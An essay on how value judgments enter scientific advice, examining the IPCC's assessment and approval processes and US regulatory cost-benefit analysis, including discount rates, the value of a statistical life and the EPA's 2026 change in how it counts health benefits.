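The panel has 195 member governments and does no research of its own. Thousands of volunteer scientists produce its assessments about every six years, according to *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Pearce and Mahony, 2023). Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III mitigation, mainly cutting emissions. Governments approve the outline of each report before the authors start and the summary after they finish.

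Governments got this role for political reasons. In a 2022 history of the panel, De Pryck recounts that scientists in the late 1980s thought they already had enough evidence for a climate treaty. The United States, then the largest emitter, feared the cost of regulation and wanted countries to agree on "the facts" first. It accepted a scientific panel but insisted that governments run it. The separation of facts from policy therefore began partly as a way to delay policy. The first report, in 1990, still mixed the two, and Working Group III served as a forum for debating what countries should do. Several developing countries objected because scientists from rich countries far outnumbered theirs, and they did not want a treaty to take shape in that forum. Separate negotiations produced the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and since then the panel has presented itself more firmly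 as a scientific body.

The full reports run to thousands of pages, but each has a Summary for Policymakers of about thirty. Delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors until no government objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which makes it hard for a government to insert a false statement, though it can still get true ones deleted. This process is almost the opposite of the science court, which would have barred anyone with a stake from judging. The advantage, as De Pryck points out, is that governments find it hard to challenge an agreed finding later in treaty talks. The drawback is a bland message, which she calls damning but politically inoffensive because it deals in generalities that blame nobody.

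### What counts as dangerous

The UN climate convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Nobody can say what is dangerous without deciding whose losses count and how much risk is too much. In its chapter on key vulnerabilities, the IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* repeated the panel's 2001 position that science can provide essential evidence for deciding what is dangerous, but "such decisions are value judgments determined through socio-political processes". It added that choosing which vulnerabilities to call "key" also takes value judgments, which was a franker admission because the chapter itself makes that choice.

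In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The IPCC's findings informed the target, but the governments chose it.

The line is harder to keep when authors present the evidence governments need to make such a choice. A Working Group II chapter in the 2001 report included a diagram that became known as the "burning embers". It has five columns, one for each "reason for concern": threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of damage, total damage worldwide, and large abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. The vertical axis shows temperature, and each column shades from white through yellow to red as the risk grows. The authors blurred the colours to show uncertainty and the part their own judgment had played. They wanted policymakers to decide for themselves where danger begins.

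This works well in one respect, because the columns are kept separate and an islander can look mainly at the first and a finance minister at the fourth. But the colours within a column already involve some weighting. To shade the fourth, someone has to decide whether total damage means money lost or people harmed. The two measures can give different results because poor people have little to lose in money terms.

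Government reviewers criticized the diagram for opposite reasons. A reviewer for the United States thought that even implying there was enough evidence to judge what is dangerous came too close to prescribing policy, while others thought the diagram far too conservative about where danger starts. Drafts of the 2007 chapter also drew opposing criticism. An American reviewer found the chapter so prescriptive that it verged on the "theological", and a German reviewer wanted it to engage more with 2°C as the threshold. The 2007 report omitted the diagram but described the five categories in words and judged the concerns stronger than in 2001. In 2009 a group of scientists published an updated diagram in a journal, with the risks starting at lower temperatures, and the panel included the diagram again in 2014. That year's draft engaged more closely with the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, and British delegates,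 supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines so that the figure would appear scientifically neutral.

Leaving the diagram out in 2007 was no more neutral than printing it. The omission was hardest on delegations with few staff, who had to work out from the chapters what the diagram would have shown at a glance. Publishing the criteria for each colour, as in the 2014 version, was a better answer to the reviewers. Yellow meant that scientists could already detect the effects and attribute them to climate change with at least medium confidence. Red meant severe and widespread effects. Evidence can largely settle whether the criteria for yellow are met, but applying those for red still depends on what one considers severe.

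### The 2014 summary on mitigation

Even ordinary statistics can raise the problem. In April 2014, delegates met in Berlin to approve the Working Group III summary. The draft grouped countries' emissions by income, using the World Bank's categories, and showed that most of the growth since 2000 had come from upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. The 1992 convention divides countries differently, into a fixed list of industrialised countries, which took on the main duties, and all others. Several delegations feared that a new grouping would lead to a new division of duties in the treaty due the following year. Approval requires consensus, so the material grouped by income was removed from the summary but stayed in the longer chapters.

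The dispute was about which emissions figures to print, and hardly about the amounts themselves. In 2010 China emitted more than any other country, but the average American emitted more than twice as much as the average Chinese person. If one counts everything emitted since 1850, the United States and Europe rank well ahead of China. If one assigns emissions to the countries that buy the goods, part of China's total moves to its customers. All of these comparisons are accurate, so choosing which to print is a matter of framing.

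The objectors had a case, because a grouping that scientists pick for convenience can affect what a country has to pay for, and the people affected should be able to contest it. But they did so by deleting the groupings in a session closed to the press. Officials thus made the value choice instead of scientists, and anyone who read only the published summary could not tell that there had been one. Printing two or three groupings side by side would have served everyone better. The consensus rule makes this difficult, because each delegation can block a grouping it dislikes but cannot insist on one it wants. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international agreements, complained afterwards that delegates had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject.

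### Who cuts emissions in the models

Working Group III also reports modelled pathways, scenarios of how the world could stay within a temperature limit. Modellers typically set the limit, and a program searches for the mix of technologies and emissions cuts that meets it at the lowest total cost. Politicians often say that emissions must fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C. That figure is the median of a group of these scenarios in the panel's 2022 report, so it depends partly on what the modellers chose to minimise.

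Suppose a richer and a poorer country together have to cut emissions by 100 tonnes. In the richer country, the first tonne costs $3 to avoid and each further tonne costs $6 more than the last. In the poorer one, the first tonne costs $1 and each further tonne costs $2 more than the last. The figures are invented, but in models, cuts do tend to be cheaper in poorer countries.

| Rule | Cut by richer country (tonnes) | Cut by poorer country (tonnes) | Cost to richer country | Cost to poorer country | Total cost |
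|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost | 25 | 75 | $1,875 | $5,625 | $7,500 |
| Equal cuts | 50 | 50 | $7,500 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| Lowest total cost, and the richer country pays the poorer one $3,125 | 25 | 75 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |

Under the first rule, the poorer country makes three-quarters of the cuts and bears three-quarters of the cost. Someone who thinks a dollar matters more to people in the poorer country may prefer equal cuts, although they cost a third more in total. With these numbers, that person would prefer equal cuts after giving a poorer person's dollar more than 1.8 times the weight of a richer person's.

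Modellers reply that a pathway shows where cuts are cheapest, not who should pay for them, and the third row supports this. If the payment is made, the richer country does better than under equal cuts and the poorer one does no worse. But a pathway printed without the payment looks like a finding about what the poorer country should do. In its 2022 summary, the panel acknowledged that most of the pathways make no explicit assumptions about fairness between countries, and declared itself neutral about the assumptions behind them. That declaration is honest, but it does little to help a reader who sees only the 43%.

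Discount rates, which give costs less weight the later they fall, have a similar effect between generations. The higher the rate, the more a model postpones cuts and relies on taking carbon dioxide out of the air later. The pathways for the 2014 report relied heavily on growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which nobody had done at anywhere near the required scale. Critics such as the climate scientist Kevin Anderson objected that the modellers were telling politicians what they wanted to hear, that the targets were still within reach. Since 2015 the technology has appeared increasingly often in national plans. The panel never recommended it, but its place in the panel's scenarios may have helped make it a normal option.

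Modellers who submit more runs have more influence on the results. Ida Sognnæs and Glen Peters of CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, analysed the 2022 findings. They found that about half of the scenarios came from a single study, that most of the models came from European institutions, and that the studies with many scenarios substantially influenced the summary. Each model tends to reach a given target in its own way. If a median counts every scenario once, a team that submits fifty runs has ten times the weight of a team that submits five, although nobody decided that it should.

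### Can careful wording keep values out?

The panel's defenders can reply that these are failures of presentation, and that scientists who state their uncertainty properly need no value judgments. Douglas used the rat livers to argue that inductive risk also arises in choosing methods and interpreting evidence. She rejects the defenders' reply because someone must still judge whether the stated uncertainty is accurate enough.

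Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, replies with the panel as his example. He wants to keep values out of scientific advice because elected institutions should set collective goals, and they cannot do so if a handful of experts have already built goals into the findings. He grants that Douglas's argument would succeed if scientists had to give plain answers, such as "dioxin causes cancer" or "it does not". He argues that they can instead report a range rather than one reading of ambiguous slides, run several models, vary the level of statistical significance and show what changes, or make a finding conditional on a disputed assumption.

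Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities, while Betz allows them to make weaker claims when they know less. Douglas had pointed out that estimates of uncertainty are themselves uncertain. Betz answers that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic" or "coal burns", which people act on without worrying about inductive risk. In the extreme case, scientists can report that they do not know what a policy would do.

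Betz takes as his model the panel's guidance note for authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists understand a process poorly and should report only that. In the higher states, they know whether a quantity will rise or fall, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full probability distribution. Betz reads the note as telling authors to move down a step when they cannot support a claim. If experts disagree about the probability of an outcome, for example, authors should give a range without a probability.

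The philosopher Stephen John has answered that a hedged claim is still only as good as the evidence behind it, and somebody has to choose which evidence to admit. The panel relies mostly on peer-reviewed work and makes little use of government and industry reports. It has reason to be careful. De Pryck recalls that its 2007 assessment said the Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035, because a document it cited had misprinted 2350. But a strict rule about sources guards mainly against false alarms, and it may leave a real danger unreported because the studies are too new. John also suggests that reports hedged thoroughly enough to be free of values would be so complicated that policymakers would need interpreters, who would face the same choices.

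The panel's scales for expressing uncertainty are a fair test of the argument. O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* (2022) describes two. One expresses confidence in words, from very low to very high, according to how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. The other attaches words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "extremely unlikely" at most 5%. IPCC authors often use both at once. In 2013 they judged that climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was likely to lie between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to exceed 6°C (medium confidence).

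A planner might want to know whether to prepare for a sensitivity above 4.5°C. "Likely" leaves up to a third of the probability outside the range, and the IPCC did not state how much of it lies at the top, so the chance could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third. If failing to prepare is four times as bad as preparing needlessly, the planner should prepare when the chance exceeds 20%, but cannot tell whether it does. "Medium confidence" does not help, because it is not a number that can be used in the calculation. The statement is honest, as Betz requires, but nearly useless to this planner. It is sufficient for someone whose threshold is 40%, since the chance is at most about a third. By 2021 research had narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C, so more science was part of the remedy.

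Sea level is a harder case for Betz. In 2007 the panel gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, and noted that this left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists could not yet model well. Betz could hardly fault the wording, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres as the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist who has written for the panel, and his colleagues argued that this did policymakers a disservice, since coastal managers would want to know about a very large rise even if it were improbable. Another group of researchers reviewed a range of the panel's projections and concluded that its procedures tend to "err on the side of least drama".

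The panel could have given a fuller statement by adding a second, low-confidence range that included the ice sheets. Authors can generally choose whether to state a finding vaguely with more confidence or precisely with less. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* defends this practice and calls for a systematic way of making these trade-offs. The guidance also leaves room for misunderstanding. *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020), a study of three of the panel's special reports, found that authors used confidence terms increasingly often and that those interviewed were persistently confused about how the scales fit together.

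Betz is right that a scientist can always hedge a claim until it carries almost no inductive risk. Someone still has to decide how much to hedge, and the panel cannot hedge completely because it has promised to be relevant to policy. "The seas will rise" is almost certain, but it is too vague to help a port authority plan a sea wall. Authors can report several versions of a finding side by side, from precise but doubtful to vague but secure, so that the port authority can choose by its own threshold for certainty. In most cases that leaves the authors only small judgments, though in thirty pages they can give only a limited number of findings in more than one version.

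John sketches a different defence. Courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt for moral reasons, but jurors need not consult those reasons in each case. The panel might likewise apply one strict standard to every claim, with values justifying the standard but playing no part in assessing each claim. This explains quite well why so many governments accept its findings. It also means that people who fear a missed danger more than a false alarm get less from the panel than they need, so they could reasonably want a say in setting the standard.

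IPCC authors seem torn between keeping their work value-free and making it useful to policymakers. Gundersen (2020), in *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, interviewed climate scientists who had written for the panel. They aimed for the value-free ideal both when advising policymakers and when speaking publicly on political issues. They also believed that scientists have a moral responsibility and should produce work that policymakers can use, and Gundersen argues that these beliefs challenge the ideal. An author who asks which findings a minister needs is already judging what matters. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, found a similar tension among 47 climate scientists and science communicators in the United States and Britain, a broader group than the panel's authors. Some thought that campaigning would make science look biased, while others thought that keeping quiet about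 the danger would fail the public.

### Mapping several pathways

Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired Working Group III for the 2014 report, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch have proposed an alternative to the usual division of labour, in which politicians set the goal and scientists find the means. They argue that people often cannot judge a goal until they know what the means would do. Someone may favour limiting warming to 1.5°C until they learn that a particular route to it would turn a large area of farmland over to energy crops. They might then prefer a looser target, or keep the target and eat less meat.

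So they want assessors to work as map-makers. The assessors would find out from policymakers and other groups which goals and values are in dispute, and map several pathways that reflect them. For each pathway, they would set out the costs, the side effects, the benefits for other goals and the values it assumes. The public and its representatives would then debate the pathways and might change their goals as well as their route, and the assessors would redraw the map. Because the assessors state the values behind each pathway, nobody has to pretend that it is free of them.

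For the two countries above, a map would show all three rows, with a note that the first counts every dollar the same, whoever pays it. That would be a clear improvement on a single median. This approach would also have suited the Berlin dispute, where several ways of grouping countries could have appeared side by side.

The main objection is that map-makers choose which routes to draw. The researchers Silke Beck and Jeroen Oomen argue that the panel has also acted as a "corridor-maker", because its models search for low-cost routes within a growing economy and rarely include others. Six pathways from such models may look like an open choice yet omit the one that much of the public would have picked. Modellers have begun to explore scenarios that don't assume growth by default, but someone must still choose to run them.

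Assessors cannot map every route, so it matters who may ask for one. Mazur's method of writing to the parties would work here. Assessors could invite the groups affected, including those with no delegation, to name routes they think are missing, and publish the requests they turned down with the reasons. Line-by-line approval would still be an obstacle, since governments could delete an awkward route from the summary, as they deleted the income groups. The panel's procedures allow a government to put its differing view of a report on record. Delegates could agree to do that instead of deleting text, but they value their blocking power and have shown little sign of wanting to give it up.

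### The panel in 2026

The panel depends on governments taking part, and its largest funder has now left. In 2025 the Trump administration told federal employees to take no part in the next assessment, according to Pulver in *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties*. On 7 January 2026 President Trump withdrew the United States from both the panel and the 1992 convention. A campaigner at the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Los Angeles Times (*Trump withdraws U.S. from 66 international organizations and treaties*, 2026) that American scientists can still contribute as individuals, but the country can no longer help to guide the assessments. The United States also can no longer delete sentences from the summaries, and it loses whatever obligation came from having approved them, which was most of what governments' ownership of the findings had achieved.

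The remaining members cannot agree on when to publish the seventh assessment. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the three working group reports by 2028, when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted that deadline. After a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 ended without a decision, Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) counted six failed attempts to agree on a schedule since 2024.

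Choosing a date involves both facts and values. How long authors and reviewers need is a question of fact, but how to weigh wider participation against having the evidence in time is a value choice. Ministers from a group of mostly European and island states blamed "entrenched interests" for the delay, and several of the countries asking for more time do export oil or gas. But the argument for a slower schedule does not depend on who makes it. Joyce Kimutai, the climate scientist who represents Kenya, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). Scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time for the panel to use their research, or to get leave from their jobs for its unpaid work. De Pryck notes that only a third of the contributors to the last assessment came from the global South, and that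 the panel took adaptation seriously only after scientists from those countries pressed for it.

Zambia suggested that the panel could get more of both by keeping the 2028 date while stopping review periods from overlapping and giving developing countries more support. This resembles the Denver bullet that did better on every measure, but it would cost money, and the panel depends on voluntary contributions. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reported that delegates resumed the meeting online in December and agreed on a budget for 2027. They postponed the timetable decision again, to a session in Singapore in March 2027.

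## Cost-benefit analysis in United States regulation

Federal agencies in the United States weigh outcomes against each other in dollars and publish the result, whereas the IPCC leaves that weighing to governments. Before an agency issues a major rule, usually one that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, its economists estimate the rule's costs and benefits. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies not to regulate unless the potential benefits to society outweighed the potential costs. President Clinton's 1993 order, which still applies, also tells agencies to consider effects that are hard to quantify. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, checks the analyses and writes the instructions for them.

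### The steps of an analysis

In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered its annual average limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across. They come from power plants, engines and other sources, and contribute to heart and lung disease. The agency published an analysis of the effects it expected the new limit to have in 2032.

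The analysis starts from a baseline, here a forecast of air quality in 2032 if the limit stays at 12. The forecast is a factual input, but the analysts make a framing choice when they decide which other rules and trends to include. If they assume that most coal plants will close anyway, a limit on coal smoke will appear to have low costs and few benefits.

Picking the options to compare is another framing choice. The EPA calculated the net benefits of four versions of a 2014 plan to cut carbon dioxide from power plants, according to *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026), a report from the research institute Resources for the Future. A version the EPA did not analyze might have had higher net benefits than all four.

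The analysts then estimate the physical effects: how much pollution falls, how much cleaner the air gets where people live, and how many fewer people fall ill or die. For the limit of 9 micrograms, the EPA estimated that up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays would be avoided in 2032. Drawing on her time as an EPA official, McCabe (2026) writes in *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* that cost estimates come largely from companies' own predictions, which outside experts can challenge during public review. All of these are factual inputs, though some contain assumptions that evidence did not settle.

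To compare deaths with dollars, analysts put a dollar amount on each effect. This is a value choice, even when wage data and surveys inform it. Analysts also give later effects less weight than earlier ones, and how much less is largely a value choice too.

The last step is to add up the gains and losses. The usual method counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, so a rule that cost a thousand poor households $100 each and brought one rich man $150,000 would pass. Counting dollars equally is a value choice, as it was in the least-cost climate pathways. It also makes the method of little use when the only question is who pays, because moving a billion dollars from one group to another leaves the total unchanged. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) relays the argument of Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that the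 required analysis gives no useful guidance for many tax and benefit rules.

For the particle limit, the EPA announced up to $46 billion in net benefits in 2032 and as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Together those figures imply a cost of about $600 million. If the 4,500 avoided deaths were the only benefit, the limit's benefits would exceed its cost as long as avoiding one death was worth more than about $135,000. If the agency had overestimated the avoided deaths tenfold, this break-even value would be about $1.3 million, far below the roughly $10 million that American agencies use. Publishing the break-even value would have been more informative than publishing the $77 ratio, because it shows that people can disagree widely about the value of avoiding a death, and about the science, and still agree that this limit is worth its cost.

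### Risk assessment and risk management

In the 1970s, companies accused federal agencies of distorting the science on suspect chemicals to justify rules they had already chosen. Industry groups wanted a central panel of scientists, rather than the regulators, to evaluate the science. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. The committee distinguished risk assessment, estimating how large a risk is, from risk management, deciding what to do about it. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people take in, and how large the resulting risk to the population is. Managers then consider costs, practicality and what the public will accept.

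The committee wanted a clear distinction but not separate institutions. It also acknowledged that assessors cannot finish their work on evidence alone, and listed several dozen points where the science is inconclusive and they must choose between plausible assumptions. It recommended that agencies write down default assumptions in advance, so that nobody could choose one to suit a particular chemical.

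The best-known default is the straight line, which assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose all the way to zero. Suppose that 100 units a day of a chemical give tumours to an extra 10 rats in every 100, and that people take in 0.01 units a day. On the straight line, the risk is 1 in 100,000 for each person, or 100 cancers among 10 million people exposed. If doses below 1 unit are harmless, there is no risk at that intake. Experiments on rats cannot show which is right, because detecting a risk of 1 in 100,000 would take at least hundreds of thousands of them. The straight line is the cautious choice. The choice involves the same inductive risk as Douglas's rat livers, except that here the agency makes it once, for all chemicals, and publishes it.

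Caution of this kind compounds. If three defaults each triple the estimate, 100 predicted cancers may really be about 4. A manager who adds a safety margin without knowing that the assessors have already added several counts the same caution twice. Cautious figures are fine for deciding which chemicals to study further, but a cost-benefit analysis needs a best estimate because it compares the cancers with costs that nobody has inflated in the same way.

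Field (1997), in *Scientific Facts vs. Political Values*, wants advisers to be open about the value judgments behind their standards of evidence. Published defaults achieve this. In a discussion by Cannon, Johnston and Livermore (2014), in *Science & Policy Roundtable*, Jason Johnston mentions the idea of an agency that only assesses science. The law professor Michael Livermore answers that moving the science to another body would not achieve this openness, because the new agency would still be making mixed judgments of science and policy. He adds that where the government has tried this, as in workplace health, it isn't clear that decisions rely more on science. He also warns that if everything is always uncertain, the defaults will always determine the outcome.

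For fine particles, the straight line rests on much better evidence than it does for most chemicals, because researchers have studied people breathing ordinary air. The Harvard Six Cities study found in the 1990s that early deaths were more common in cities with more fine particles. Hubbell and Krupnick report that expert panels have consistently judged the evidence to support a straight line with no safe level. Some newer studies find that risk climbs faster at low concentrations, in which case the line is not cautious enough. Johnston thinks that there is no true linear relationship and that predicting lives saved from the slope of a line is highly misleading. Hubbell helped build the EPA's method, so he is not neutral, but many more reviewers agree with him than with Johnston. Both sides accept that the estimates are less certain at the lowest concentrations.

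Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, describes how industries facing an expensive new standard after the Six Cities study helped to win two laws. One gives outsiders the raw data behind federally funded studies, and the other lets them request corrections to information that agencies publish. Before that, disinterested experts had usually reviewed the technical quality of research, while affected groups argued about how to use it. Wagner objects that the laws bring affected groups into the technical review, where they can attack any convention that scientists accept but have not formally tested. This is a fair criticism of a process that only well-funded groups can afford to use, but it does not show that outsiders should have no say in defaults such as the straight line, which are partly policy.

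### The value of a statistical life

Agencies convert avoided deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that reduction. In Hubbell and Krupnick's example, people pay an average of $10 each to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people would together pay $1 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The figure is not the value of any particular person's life or an amount anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

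Economists estimate the value of a statistical life in two main ways. They compare the pay of similar workers in jobs with different death rates, so that if people earn $500 a year more for an extra 1 in 20,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million. Or they ask people in surveys what they would pay for a little more safety. The EPA's standard figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which it raises for inflation and rising incomes. According to Hubbell and Krupnick, a recent review by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew on 277 studies from 49 countries.

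Researchers can measure, more or less well, how people trade money against risk. Wages may reflect ignorance or desperation as much as preference, since some workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are and some have no other offer. Even with perfect data, applying a roofer's trade-off to a child with asthma near a power plant would be a value choice, because the roofer accepted his risk in return for pay and the child did not. Using one figure for everyone is also a value choice. Poorer people pay less for safety because they have less to spend, and agencies use a national average partly to avoid assigning a lower value to their deaths. Hubbell and Krupnick say that decades of review and use show the uncertainties to be acceptable. Reviewers can establish that economists have measured willingness to pay properly, but not that willingness to pay is what ought to count.

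People notice these choices when someone explains them plainly. Around 2002 the EPA included in some analyses an alternative calculation that valued the death of a person over 70 at about 37% less than that of a younger adult, based on an older British survey. Newspapers called it the "senior death discount", older people protested, and in 2003 the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that the EPA would stop using it. There is a respectable argument for counting years of life instead of lives, but the agency did not have to persuade the public of it before using it in calculations.

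### Discounting

Discounting converts a future sum into the amount that would count the same today. At a rate *r*, damage D that occurs *t* years from now counts as

D / (1 + *r*)^*t*

Discounted at 7% a year, $1 billion of damage in 100 years counts today as about $1.2 million. At 3% it counts as $52 million, and at 2% as $138 million. An agency using a 2% rate could justify spending more than a hundred times as much to prevent the same damage as an agency using 7%.

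There are two common reasons to discount. Money spent on a rule could have gone into investments that grow, and people generally prefer having things sooner. A formula that economists often use shows where the facts end:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is how fast people's consumption will grow, a factual input that is hard to forecast. The other two terms are value choices. δ is how much less a person's welfare counts because they live later, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Two economists may both expect growth of 2%. If one sets δ at 0 and η at 1, the discount rate is 2%. If the other sets δ at 1% and η at 1.5, the rate is 4%, and the billion dollars is discounted to $20 million.

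Discounting also applies to deaths. A cancer may take twenty years to kill, so a $10 million benefit from preventing it counts as $6.7 million at a 2% discount rate and $2.6 million at 7%. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* called this a "value-laden choice" that makes it harder for rules against cancer to pass. Defenders answer that people usually pay less to avoid a risk twenty years off. That is a good answer for a smoker weighing his own future, but not when the person who saves the money and the person who gets the cancer belong to different generations.

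### Circular A-4

OMB sets the rates in its instructions to agencies, which since 2003 have been in a document called Circular A-4.

| OMB's instructions | Rate | What $1 billion of damage in 100 years counts for today |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1992 | 10% | $73,000 |
| From 1992 | 7% | $1.2 million |
| 2003 | 7% and 3% | $1.2 million and $52 million |
| 2023 | 2%, lower for the distant future | at least $138 million |
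| 2025 | 7% and 3% again | $1.2 million and $52 million |

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB told agencies to show results at discount rates of both 7% and 3%. The 7% was an estimate of the pre-tax return on private investment, and the 3% was roughly what long-term government bonds had paid, after inflation, over the previous thirty years. Agencies could also test a lower rate when a rule affected later generations. Both rates were based on evidence, but evidence could not settle whether to use the return to investors or to savers, and OMB avoided that choice by asking for both.

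In April 2023 the Biden administration published a 91-page draft revision. Hay and Xie (2023) compare it with the old text section by section in *Circular A-4*. Because bond returns had fallen, the same thirty-year method now gave a rate of 1.7%. OMB took comments from the public and from eight invited reviewers, and the final version of November 2023 set the rate at 2%. The 0.3-point increase reduced the present value of the billion dollars from $185 million to $138 million. OMB also dropped the 7% rate, citing newer economic research.

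The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the discount rate in its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*. It called the rate "an ethical choice, not an objective one" and said that drawing a number from a hat would be just as scientific. The think tank was consistent, since it also called the old 3% rate arbitrary. It was right that OMB had made an ethical choice in letting savers' behaviour stand for what society owes the future, but the comparison with drawing from a hat overstated the point. Once OMB had made that choice, bond data narrowed the rate to between about 1% and 3%, and a fall in returns was a reason to lower it.

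Xie's comparison of the draft with the final text shows that the final version also kept a recommendation on distributional weighting, under which agencies could count a dollar for more when it went to a poorer person. With the circular's default weights, a dollar counted about 2.6 times as much for someone on half the median income as for someone on the median, and about 0.4 times as much for someone on twice the median. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends such weights as a way to correct a bias against people on lower incomes, whose willingness to pay is limited by what they have. Opponents reply that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor than regulations on products such as refrigerators. Research on how much an extra dollar matters to people at different incomes helped OMB choose the weights. Whether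 agencies should use them to rank policies is a question about fairness, which OMB answered with a nonbinding recommendation.

The 2023 text had governed new proposals for less than a year when President Trump took office again. In an order of 31 January 2025, he instructed OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, and told agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. The order cited no new findings about bonds, investment or incomes. Evidence had driven part of the 2023 change, chiefly the cut in the discount rate from 3% to 2%, and none of the reversal. An administration may hold different values from its predecessor, but very few of the voters who had just elected this one can have known that the discount rate would change as a result.

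### Fine particles and ozone in 2026

In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on emissions from gas turbines at power plants. On page 215 of the version it first posted, the agency said it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, the main ingredient of smog (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, Bloomberg). It would still estimate the tonnes of pollution avoided and the costs to industry.

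The EPA justified the change by saying that its earlier practice of putting money values on health effects had "often provided the public with a false sense of precision", especially as the air got cleaner and the effects less certain. A spokesperson said the agency was still considering health effects even though it no longer monetized them. The EPA will resume doing so once updated models meet its standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026).

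The complaint about precision has some merit. Johnston had made much the same criticism of the particle estimates twelve years earlier, and Livermore thought it a hard question whether the EPA should publish one central estimate or a broad range. A press release offering "as much as $77" per dollar invites more confidence than the studies deserve. But Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, pointed out to Bloomberg that the agency could publish a range, as it had before. A 2024 analysis had put the turbine rule's benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to the article *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. If a stricter rule cost $20 million a year, its benefits would exceed its cost anywhere in that range. If it cost $60 million, readers could see from the range that the benefits might not cover the cost.

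Hubbell and Krupnick's best point is that costs are uncertain too. Companies often find cheaper ways to comply than anyone predicted, and the EPA concedes in its analysis of the turbine rule that its cost estimates may be too high. It discusses this uncertainty in six lines, gives no range, and still reports the costs in dollars. An agency that distrusted uncertain figures in general would have left out the dollar values of both costs and health benefits. Leaving out only the health benefits gives health an effective value of zero in the sum, whatever officials intend. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, said in KIOS's public radio report *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

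The EPA's analysis stopped at tonnes of emissions, which left out a factual input as well as a value choice, because hardly anyone can judge what a tonne of nitrogen oxides does to people's lungs. A defender could say the agency removed only the value choice, much as the IPCC tries to do, but that would have meant estimating the number of deaths and leaving the public to decide what avoiding them is worth.

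Two of the agency's other arguments mix facts and values in less obvious ways. In one, it questioned whether to count benefits from cleaning air that already meets the national limits, which it described as the divide between clean air and unacceptable pollution. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that the limit is a policy instrument and that people still die from particles below it, though estimates there are less certain. Officials chose 9 micrograms partly by deciding how much risk to accept, so anyone who treats that number as the point where harm stops is mistaking a decision for a scientific finding.

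The EPA also objected that reductions in particles and ozone had supplied most of the measured benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants. This is a framing dispute. One could reasonably argue that if particles are the problem, the agency should regulate them directly rather than through a mercury rule. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that an analysis should count every important effect, good or bad, intended or not. When Congress cut the speed limit to 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel, fewer people died on the roads, and it would be strange to leave out the avoided deaths. Their view seems right for judging whether a rule does more good than harm. Whether Congress meant the agency to use a mercury rule to reduce particles is a separate question about legal powers.

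People outside the government can still estimate the dollar value of pollution harm. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, put the air-pollution harm from repealing federal standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. The EPA's decision therefore didn't remove dollar values from the debate, but the government no longer has to publish or defend them.

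### Whitman v. American Trucking

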